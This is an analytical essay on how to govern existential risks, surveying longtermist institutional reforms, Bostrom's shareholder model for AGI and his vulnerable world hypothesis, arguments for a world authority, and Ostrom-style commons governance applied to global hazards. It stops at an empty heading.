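The 2017 report makes three recommendations. One is to develop rules for research into cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, before scientists begin large outdoor tests. Another is to rehearse for an engineered pandemic. Governments and health agencies already held exercises, but mostly for natural outbreaks within one country or region, and exercises about deliberate attacks tended to use known diseases such as plague and smallpox. The Global Priorities Project wanted international plans for a pathogen altered to defeat the usual countermeasures. Officials would first talk through what each of them would do and when. Later exercises could test communications and finally move real staff and equipment.

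A rehearsal can show officials what is missing while there is still time to get it, though it does not stop anyone from making a virus. In 2002 the United States government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American, partly because an exercise had revealed how badly prepared the country was for the disease. Exercises are difficult between rivals, since a country that takes part may have to reveal what its biological defences can and cannot do. Thorough planning might be possible only among states that already trust one another, according to the report.

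The third recommendation is to build international attention, and it includes two new institutions. A small team on existential risk could start inside an existing part of the United Nations, such as the disaster-risk office, and later become a separate office. It would connect researchers with the agencies responsible for each hazard and warn of any new hazard. Future generations could also have a representative. Finland has a parliamentary committee for the future and Wales has a commissioner, but a proposal for a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations had already stalled. The Global Priorities Project acknowledged that every one of these steps might succeed and still produce no tangible result.

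John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a paper of 2020, start from the reasons governments neglect the future. Politicians want visible benefits before the next election, information about distant effects is poor, and voters cannot trust one government to keep another's promises. They propose four remedies:

- **Research institutes inside government** would report regularly on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. They would choose their own subjects, and professional associations could appoint the researchers so that politicians did not.
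- **Futures assemblies** would consist of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and paid about as much as legislators, who would spend around two years advising the government on behalf of people not yet born.
- **Posterity impact statements** would oblige legislators to publish the long-term effects of a bill. A strict version could make them pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.
- **A legislative house for future generations** would share lawmaking with a house for the living, and no bill would become law without the consent of both.

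The first three reforms are moderate, and John and MacAskill think governments could adopt them immediately. They do not recommend the fourth yet because more powerful bodies have not lasted. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary from 2008 to 2012, and they conclude that institutions with a veto or similar power are still "too partisan to survive an election cycle". Advisory bodies can be abolished too. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 but abolished it in 1995, although it had produced 750 studies and, by one estimate, helped to save about $60 billion on synthetic fuels.

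The proposed upper house is the most inventive part of the paper. Its members would be citizens chosen at random, some of them from among experts, and would not face elections. Their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. A member who served in 2040 might have her pension set in 2070 by the members then sitting, who would know that the house of 2100 would judge them in turn. Each generation of legislators would have a reason to please the next, but this would be true even if the next generation had bad values or wanted to protect its own power.

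A chamber chosen by lot, with a veto over every law, would be a radical political change because it would change who holds power, even though it would leave property and national borders as they are. John and MacAskill call reforms of this kind "entirely warranted" and expect them to take decades or centuries. They differ from Schuster and Woods here mostly on the order of changes, since they intend their moderate reforms to prepare people for stronger ones.

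Ord's recommendations in *The Precipice* are more closely tied to particular hazards. When he wrote, the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. He would raise the budget to $80 million, in line with the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, and let the staff investigate suspected breaches. He also wants each major power to have a senior official responsible for existential risk. He does not rule out larger changes, and asks researchers to explore new international institutions, both incremental and revolutionary.

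Ord compares building lasting protection to writing a constitution for humanity. The comparison partly supports the case for reform, because a good constitution fixes a few essential rules, leaves nearly everything else to later generations and includes a procedure for its own amendment. But countries have usually written constitutions after a revolution, a war or independence, when somebody had the authority and the occasion to found a new order. Humanity as a whole has no such founder, and incremental reform would not obviously produce one.

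### Shares in place of common ownership

Bostrom's 2002 paper left property aside, but in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) asks who should own and control artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI capable enough to transform the economy, work and national security. He proposes shareholders in as many countries as possible, though he presents this as an option worth comparing with others and claims no great confidence in it. He also describes it as "basically the status quo", or more exactly as an ideal that current arrangements partly resemble.

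In the fullest version, one publicly traded American company leads the development of AGI. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments buy its shares. Rivals of the United States may buy them too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Another version, closer to the present situation, has several competing companies. Bostrom does not choose between these versions.

Share ownership and voting power would be partly separate. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand, though all three earn profits. Anyone might buy Class A shares. Classes B and C could be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, with Class C shares going to founders and other key parties. If outside investors held 99 per cent of the shares as Class A and the founders held 1 per cent as Class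 C, the founders would receive 1 per cent of the dividends and cast about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widespread, but the basic design does not guarantee that they would be.

States would have two conflicting roles. The host government would regulate the company, and could block a dangerous product or halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. It would also promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make that promise credible, the company could place data centres abroad, where other governments might seize them if the United States broke it. A more elaborate scheme would give several countries cryptographic keys to the data centres in the United States. With nine countries, for example, the machines might run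 only while at least four kept sending an approval signal. Stopping them would then take six countries withholding their signals.

Bostrom prefers shares to public ownership partly because property law already exists. Investors know roughly what a share entitles them to, courts have long experience of enforcing those rights, and nobody has to negotiate a treaty first. He also expects rich and powerful shareholders to defend the company against seizure. Foreign governments with a stake in its success would, he thinks, have a little less reason to race against it or sabotage it. A national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would give foreign governments no stake. An international laboratory like CERN would be more equitable, but slow to establish, expensive for governments and hard to protect from spies.

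Bostrom supports the claim about fairness with a calculation. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so an AGI project belonging to the United States would exclude the other 95.8 per cent. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal share in the national project, its coefficient across the world would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at between 0.90 and 0.92, which is still extremely unequal but slightly less so.

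The comparison is sound but limited to private shareholding and ownership by one country. Equal ownership by everyone on Earth would score 0. Bostrom acknowledges that a project run by a reformed United Nations would be more inclusive. He rejects it mainly because the people who now have power and money would not agree to it, and because it could not be ready in time. These arguments about feasibility leave open whether common ownership would be better if people could get it. The calculation also covers only ownership, and the share classes could concentrate control much further.

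Bostrom concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more influence. He also considers whether wide ownership might hardly matter. If AI made its owners enormously rich, a slightly generous person with a thousand galaxies could give everyone alive ten solar systems by donating 0.1 per cent. He does not think anyone should rely on this. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *open global investment as a governance model for agi* was more bluntly sceptical of trusting an AI executive or a president to leave "everyone else some scraps", and would accept the model only on conditions, starting with intervention by regulators.

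Schuster and Woods would presumably object that buying a share in a machine is not the same as helping to decide whether to build it. People exposed to the danger would get a vote only if they, or someone acting for them, could pay for shares. Investors also have reason to resist a long pause in development if it would lower the value of their shares. Bostrom recognises the related problem that a careful company may be unable to pause when a rival is close behind. His single-company version deals with this by having the government ban or absorb competitors, but that gives up some of the protection against concentrated power that made shareholding attractive.

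The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the advice to keep options open. Laws and treaties against nationalisation are meant to bind later governments, when AGI might have changed what people think about work and property. Bostrom intends the model for the years before full superintelligence and expects deeper changes afterwards. But by then the shareholders would include many of the world's most powerful people, each with a personal stake in opposing those changes.

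Others in the field would give states a much larger role. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* contains a plan modelled on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a global satellite network from the 1960s. Member countries would invest in the project, and their votes would depend on how much they owned. The project would have an effective monopoly on developing AGI, with limits that would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Governments would still hold votes as shareholders, and the plan does not give every person an equal vote.

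### What reform has delivered

Some of the 2017 proposals have been partly carried out. In 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington foundation, and the Munich Security Conference held a tabletop exercise about a fictional attack in which terrorists released an engineered strain of monkeypox that killed about 270 million people. The exercise was close to what the Global Priorities Project had asked for, but private organisations ran it and no government had to act on the results.

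The report also endorsed the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was supposed to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak, although it called the facility's funds too small. The facility did badly during Covid-19. Its insurance paid out about $196 million, but only in April 2020, weeks after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic, because the contracts set strict conditions on how far the disease had to spread first. The Bank closed the facility the following year.

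The broadest diplomatic success is the Pact for the Future, which UN member states adopted in September 2024 together with a Declaration on Future Generations. Almost every government in the world accepted that it owes something to people not yet born, much as one would expect from the coalition argument. The commitments are weak, though. The Secretary-General had proposed an emergency platform to coordinate the response to global shocks, but states asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN system's response to them. They merely took note of his proposal for a special envoy for future generations. The Pact's annex on digital technology led in 2025 to a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular international dialogue, neither of which can bind governments or companies.

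The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

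On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump has since put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in October. Reformers can fairly count it in their favour that competing firms agreed on common terms. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise without breaking the law. It would be most tempted to do so when it thought a rival was about to overtake it.

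In September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met, the United States and China also announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) describes the American version of the agreement. The Chinese government uses the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The channel could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is a real gain between nuclear powers, but it gives neither government any say over the experiments that might cause the accident.

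## The case for a world authority

A government that wanted a say over dangerous experiments in another country would need an authority with power inside that country's borders. Some of the best-known researchers in the field have seriously considered such an authority. Their proposals would limit or end each state's right to decide how it arms itself and how closely it polices its laboratories. This would radically change sovereignty, but most of the proposals would leave land, firms and machines with their current owners.

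### One decision-maker at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the top decision-maker in a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code might qualify, if enough people followed it and enforced it on one another. The United Nations does not qualify, because it cannot tax anyone or stop a member from leaving.

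These very different arrangements could all solve global coordination problems. Two rival states may each build a weapon that both would prefer not to exist, whereas a singleton would have no rival to race against. But a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. If one country adopts a disastrous economic system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours may overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

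Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and regional alliances. The recent record is less clear, since the United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, mostly because empires broke up.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a more specific argument. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

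Bostrom illustrates the idea by changing one fact about physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, Szilard could not have warned other physicists without spreading the secret. The government might have closed the physics departments, but the expelled physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, police would have been searching homes for hidden glass and batteries after the loss of a few cities.

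The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
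- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and governments have the usual wide range of human motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual. In a world of eight billion, that would mean over 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, the threat of punishment would do little to protect anyone.

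He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Many people can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain from a devastating or reckless act | Submarines become easy to track, so whoever attacks first escapes retaliation | Global governance |
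| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people gain from acts that each do slight damage | Emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people misjudge a risk | A physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter | More caution |

How easy a technology is to use matters less as the damage from a single use grows. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom expects that civilisation would be destroyed within a few years if the same team could produce a pathogen that killed billions.

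### From black balls to global policing

Bostrom looks for ways to make one of the hypothesis's conditions false. Stopping all technological development would achieve this, but he thinks it is unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. People can gain time by slowing particularly dangerous research and speeding up protective research, but this is not enough where destruction stays easier than defence.

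Changing people's motives would help if the danger came from two hostile governments, but even a very successful campaign to change them would be a poor defence against malicious individuals. Suppose 10,000 people want to destroy civilisation, and the number needed to do it is somewhere between one and 10,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale so that each factor of ten is equally likely. Reducing the group to 5,000 would save the world only if the task needed more than 5,000 people. The chance of that is about 7.5 per cent, in line with Bostrom's rough estimate of 5 or 10 per cent.

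That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. The tag's cameras and microphones send a continuous feed to computers, which alert an officer if the wearer seems to be doing something suspicious. The officer can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world, at $140 a person per year, would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

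Policing would fail if a single country opted out, because its territory could become a refuge for anyone wanting to make the pathogen. Bostrom compares a state that refused on privacy grounds, however admirable its government otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Domestic surveillance also would not stop governments from attacking one another. Bostrom therefore wants an institution that could compel states to co-operate when the alternative is devastation. In principle, it could be a strong multilateral body or a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution. The argument requires the institution to be able to suppress the danger, whether or not it is legitimate.

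Bostrom argues against waiting until somebody draws a black ball. He points out that the Cold War lasted for decades, cost well over $10 trillion in nuclear weapons alone and frightened everyone involved, yet produced only limited disarmament. A blogger might explain how to turn a new biology result into a weapon within days of its publication, and nobody could build a worldwide monitoring system in that time. Governments might build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which somebody might activate. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, but says more study is needed to tell whether this would work in practice.

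### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball. He argues that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, roughly in proportion to its probability. He does not judge whether that reason outweighs the objections, and so does not conclude that governments should build the panopticon. The objections he mentions include that a pernicious ideology could capture a world government, that the majority could impose its opinions on everyone else, and that people who know they are on record could become more conformist. He also suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored suppliers of synthetic DNA.

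Bostrom's definition of devastation makes the objections he does not weigh more serious. It includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Civilisation could recover from such a disaster but not from a permanent world tyranny. Someone who cares most about humanity's long-term potential could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject the remedy, depending on how likely each outcome is. Bostrom also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, but most of the paper is about the weaker one.

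A defender of reform can also accept the hypothesis but dispute how much protection the world needs. Bostrom's case for a world authority depends on wanting a *general* ability to deal with any black ball. If the most likely black balls are biological, controlling DNA synthesis and laboratories might remove most of the danger with far smaller political changes. These controls would not protect against an unexpected black ball from another field, and nobody can say how probable that is.

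### An argument from international relations

Bostrom says more about why a world authority might be necessary than about whether one is likely. Jebari and Adler (2025) consider its likelihood in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. They define a world system of governance as one that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, use authority its members considered legitimate to settle disputes, and make international co-operation much easier. It could be a single world state or a close union of sovereign ones.

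Longtermists want to know whether humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils", after which the risk of extinction will fall to a permanently low level. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for this century, the probability of a catastrophe in the next thousand years would be 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84 per cent, and humanity would last about 600 years on average. Preventing a catastrophe today would still save everyone now alive, but it would not secure the immense future that many longtermists have in mind.

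Suppose instead that a world system appeared after 200 years and cut the risk to one in a thousand per century. The probability of surviving the whole millennium would rise from 16 per cent to about 69 per cent, and nearly all the remaining risk would come in the first two centuries. These figures are only illustrative, because Jebari and Adler do not estimate how much the risk would fall.

Jebari and Adler describe three ways a world authority could lower the risk. First, it could reduce wars between great powers, which they consider the only wars likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten extinction. Second, it could reduce competition for security in peacetime. The Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and its secret programme accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A government that did not fear a rival would have less reason to run such a programme,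 or to rush a dangerous AI system into use. Third, it could improve co-operation. During Covid-19, countries hoarded protective equipment, and some spread false claims about foreign vaccines. Jebari and Adler also point to the $2.4 trillion the world spent on armed forces in 2023, some of which could have paid for protection against other hazards.

The claim that a world system of governance would reduce war and ease co-operation is partly true by definition, since nothing counts as such a system unless it does both. The claim that one will appear is harder to establish. Jebari and Adler find versions of that prediction in three schools of international relations. Some realists, who think states care most about survival, believed that nuclear weapons would force states to accept a common power. Constructivists, who emphasise ideas and identities, have a theory in which people's desire for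 recognition leads to a world state. Many liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to bind countries so closely that war becomes virtually impossible, as in the European Union.

Agreement among three schools is less impressive than it looks, because they predict different things for different reasons and their record so far is mixed. The realist James Burnham argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to a world empire or to the destruction of civilisation, but neither has happened in the nearly eighty years since.

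### Objections to the prediction

Jebari and Adler consider four objections. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. He accepts that a world government would care about everyone, whereas the American government has reason to care mainly about the 4.2 per cent of humanity who are Americans. That might multiply the incentive to prevent extinction by about twenty, which Thorstad thinks is too little to bring a very high risk down to a very low one. Jebari and Adler answer that a world system would also remove the rivalry that causes much of the danger. This reply is persuasive about nuclear war and arms races, but less so about the threat from a lone biologist with no interest in great-power politics.

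Another objection is that the system might collapse after a few centuries, and the danger would then return. The evidence against this is mainly theorists' belief that their own preferred versions would be stable. The system might also arrive too late. Jebari and Adler reply that international institutions have grown and that world trade rose from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. But most of that rise came before the 2008 financial crisis, so a forecast based on the past fifteen years would be much less encouraging.

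The last objection comes from John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, who argues that powerful states use international institutions as tools and will not surrender their independence to them. He adds that oceans make it too difficult for any one state to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply that drones, satellites and cyberwarfare have weakened the protection of oceans. They leave the point about institutions to other scholars, although it is more damaging to the case for a peaceful union. Their reply also makes conquest look more feasible, but most advocates of global governance do not want a world empire.

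The four objections do not include world tyranny. Jebari and Adler limit their paper to extinction, so a despotism that kept everyone alive for a million years would count as a success by that measure. The case for a world authority depends on comparing the likelihood of such a regime with the likelihood of extinction, although estimates of the first are even less certain than estimates of the second.

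### A monopoly of force, or none

Advocates of a world authority disagree most sharply about who should control the weapons. Alexander Wendt, the constructivist who made the argument from recognition, predicts a world state with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. As Jebari and Adler explain his reasoning, people and nations want others to recognise them as equals with a right to exist, sometimes so much that they will sacrifice their safety for it. A dominant country can refuse others this recognition, but it must then spend resources suppressing them, and it gains little satisfaction from the respect of people it regards as inferior. Mutual recognition is therefore more stable. But a state could withdraw its recognition at any time, so Wendt concludes that only a world state could make recognition an enforceable right.

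Wendt guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to form. At Ord's level of risk, the chance of a catastrophe during those two centuries would be about 31 per cent. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) asks whether an inevitable world state could form soon enough to prevent a nuclear disaster. Lewis-Jones also cites Vaughn Shannon's complaint that calling a world state inevitable draws attention away from what people would have to do to create one.

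Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian philosopher, recommends a world government, whereas Wendt only predicts one. In *Global Democracy* (2008), he argued for a government answerable to a parliament elected directly by the world's people. He rejects hybrid schemes that divide sovereignty between states and global bodies, because he thinks someone must have final authority in a serious conflict. In *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023), he doubts that states will give up their sovereignty in time to deal with climate change, and suggests that a world government may have to begin as a despotism and become democratic later. The transition to democracy is the weak point, because a despot with a monopoly of force would have to allow the election, and there would be no foreign power to insist on it.

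The realist Daniel Deudney accepts that nuclear weapons have made anarchy between states intolerable, but he proposes a federal and republican system of mutual restraint rather than a single holder of force. States would demobilise much of their destructive power, separate its components and slow the procedures for using it. Using what remained would require the agreement of several independent authorities. For instance, a country might store its warheads hundreds of miles from its missiles, under locks that foreign inspectors also had to open. This would prevent its leaders from launching a surprise attack and the inspectors from seizing the weapons.

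Deudney thinks states are far more likely to accept verified reductions than to create a central body and give it decisive military power. His design also protects better against lock-in, because no office would be strong enough to rule the world. Campbell Craig, a scholar of international relations, is sympathetic but wants a true world state that controls all weapons of war. In Lewis-Jones's account, Craig argues that the great powers must reach this compromise before a nuclear war, and that they would never accept a liberal government led by the United States.

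Deudney's system deals better with the safe first strike than with Bostrom's other examples, because slow procedures and separated components take away the advantage of attacking first. It would do much less to stop a small group from making a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory, unless the participating states also agreed to inspect civilian research. Inspecting every laboratory would bring back some of the surveillance that makes people fear a world state. The 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority, met a similar problem where weapons and peaceful industry overlap.

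Recent proposals for an internationally enforced halt to advanced AI apply this thinking to one technology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a treaty under which nobody could operate more than a few of the most powerful chips without international monitoring. They want the signatories to be willing to destroy a data centre that defied the ban, even in a country that had not signed. Colleagues at the institute later drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition, limit the size of training runs and monitor the chips. Owners could keep their chips but would not be free to use them as they liked. These proposals go far beyond the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. They would need a few powerful states to act as one on AI, with force if necessary,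 but would not need a world government.

### Security for humanity, in whose hands?

The political scientist Nathan Sears argued in *Existential Security* (2020) that security policy should put the survival of humankind first. He thought national security policies focus on the wrong object and can make existential threats worse, as when two states make themselves feel safer by building weapons that endanger everyone. A summary of his framework lists mutual restraint and resilience among the means, with both states and global institutions responsible for them, so his position is closer to Deudney's than to support for a single world ruler.

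In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcome his attempt to define security openly but doubt that governments can simply apply the methods of national security to the whole planet. They draw on securitisation theory, which studies what happens when leaders describe an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the audience accepts this, leaders can justify measures that normal politics would not allow. For example, a government might detain people without trial during an invasion, and the public might expect this to stop when the invaders leave.

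Hobson and Corry distinguish a threat, which is direct and imminent, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that could make some future harm possible. A risk may never go away, because there is always another experiment that might lead to a pathogen. Emergency powers against existential risk could therefore become permanent and spread into ordinary life. They regard Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign so far of where this way of thinking can lead. They also call the field's attitude to security uncritical, which is a little unfair to Bostrom, since he lists the dangers, though he doesn't weigh them.

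Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for humanity. Throughout history, people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have excluded others from it, often violently. States are still very unequal, and the strongest would probably supply most of the satellites, inspectors and troops for any enforcement scheme. Hobson and Corry therefore fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite" within existing international hierarchies. *Existential security and the governance challenge* (Bernstein, 2023), a further comment in the same journal issue, refers in its subtitle to "the antinomies of securitisation", or the contradictions in turning a problem into a matter of security.

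This criticism is strongest against Bostrom's dominant superpower and weakest against Deudney's system, in which the great powers would have to give up some of their freedom to use force. Hobson and Corry do not explain how a more cautious politics would stop a first strike or a homemade plague, nor do they compare the harm from global policing with the harm from doing without it.

Lewis-Jones is more sympathetic to existential security, and much more worried about nuclear war. He cites a war game about Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a full nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. This shows that experienced players could not reliably control escalation, though it doesn't measure the real probability of nuclear war. He argues that fear of annihilation has not already pushed states into the compromises that Craig and Deudney recommend because governments also want a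 stable sense of who they are. NATO describes itself as a nuclear alliance, and confronting the same enemies has become a familiar routine over decades, which states may keep even when it puts their survival at risk.

If he is right, better arguments about extinction will not be enough to create a world authority. Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to move towards "common security", in which rivals protect themselves together instead of against one another. He accepts that states will do this only if they can present it as in their national interest. Hobson and Corry would see a danger in that concession, because the most powerful states are best able to define humanity's security as their own interest.

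## The case for commons governed at many levels

One way to govern shared resources is through many bodies at different levels, from village councils to international agencies. Part of the appeal is that the strongest states could hardly run the world's security for their own benefit if no single body held enough power to do so. Supporters think users can often make and enforce joint rules without a world state or common ownership of the whole economy. Their best evidence comes from pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, so their case depends heavily on how far that evidence applies to anything larger.

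### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of why people ruin shared resources. He imagined a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders use it, and an extra cow would earn its owner $100 but cost the herders a total of $150 in lost grazing. The owner bears only $15 of that cost, so he still gains $85. But if all ten add a cow, each earns $100 and loses $150.

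Hardin proposed dividing the resource into private property or keeping it public and rationing access. He called the general solution "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" and wanted to apply it to population growth, his main concern. Many readers concluded that only owners or governments could save a commons. Thirty years later, Hardin conceded that he should have specified an *unmanaged* commons.

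The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, studied commons that people did manage. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Anyone who stayed too long would meet the boat that was due there next. Ostrom also studied failures, including other Turkish fisheries, and compared the two groups in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She found eight features that the lasting institutions tended to share:

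1. Everyone knows where the resource begins and ends, and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
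7. Outside authorities let the users make their own rules.
8. Larger systems organise these tasks in nested layers, with small units inside bigger ones.

These design principles work mainly by giving people reason to believe that others will co-operate too. A farmer who takes irrigation water out of turn during a dry week might pay only a small fine, but he learns that someone is watching, and his neighbours learn that they aren't the only ones obeying the rules. A heavy penalty for a first offence might turn him against the arrangement.

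Ostrom's principles refute the claim that people must choose between private property and state control. They don't guarantee success, and Ostrom never claimed that communities always succeed. In 2010, Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported, though nearly all the evidence concerned local resources.

### What survives at world scale

In *Design principles for global commons*, Paul Stern (2011), a social scientist at the US National Research Council, examined whether each of Ostrom's principles would work for the whole planet. He first described how her cases were unusually favourable. A local commons typically has between a few dozen and a few thousand users, who share a culture and depend on the resource for much of their living. They know when they are using it, and they suffer if they exhaust it.

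A global commons has millions or billions of users. Most of them damage it without intending to, for instance by driving to work, and much of the harm falls on people in other countries or later generations. Learning from experience is harder too. Villagers who overfish one year can fish less the next, but carbon dioxide goes on affecting the climate for at least a thousand years, and an extinct species doesn't return. There is also no second planet to compare with ours, whereas villagers can compare their pasture with the one in the next valley.

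Stern rejects only the first of the eight principles outright. Nobody can usefully draw a boundary around the users of the climate, although national borders still mark where a government can enforce a rule. He thinks the second might apply. Because the effects of carbon dioxide are practically irreversible, for example, governments could limit a country's total emissions over 40 years instead of setting a target for the final year. That rule would suit the atmosphere's condition much as Törbel's rule suited its pasture.

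He accepts the other six but rewrites several of them. "Most users" can't meaningfully take part in making rules when the users are all of humanity, so he asks that the full range of interested and affected parties take part. He wants monitors to be independent of the heaviest users, because a coal company knows most about its own emissions and has a reason to under-report them. Penalties and dispute settlement remain important, but the parties may live under different legal systems or in different centuries.

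Letting users make their own rules can even do harm at this scale. A province that fills its own air with soot has a reason to stop, whereas one whose smoke drifts abroad may happily vote to continue. Stern therefore thinks higher authorities may have to restrict local freedom in some respects and actively help in others, such as by giving households money and advice for insulating their homes. He also adds four principles:

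- invest in science
- combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation
- plan for institutions to change as knowledge improves
- use several types of institution together

### Danger as a shared resource

Stern extends the principles to emerging technologies, whose risks he treats as common-pool hazards. Safety from a leak can be thought of as a shared stock that each dangerous experiment slightly depletes. If 100 laboratories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a catastrophic pathogen, each can reasonably regard its own risk as tiny, but together they create a risk of about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century. The laboratories are in the position of Hardin's herders, except that most of the people who would suffer take no part in the experiments.

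The American nuclear power industry shows that firms can partly govern a hazard of this kind. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies realised that a disaster at any plant could close them all, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, grade each plant from 1 to 5, and chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. This comes close to the monitoring and graduated penalties that Ostrom described. But there were only a few companies, they already had licences to lose, and a government regulator could shut their reactors.

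DNA synthesis is a harder case. In 2009 several companies that make DNA to order formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The checks cost money, so a company outside the consortium can skip them and undercut its members. A buyer with something to hide will also look for such a company, so the orders that escape screening are likely to be more dangerous than average.

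Graduated penalties, too, suit some hazards better than others. On a pasture they can start small because a first offence rarely does much harm, but any penalty imposed after the release of an engineered plague would be useless. They can still apply to earlier lapses, such as a missed inspection or a broken air filter, if people report them, but not to lapses in a laboratory that nobody knows exists.

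### Ostrom's case for many centres

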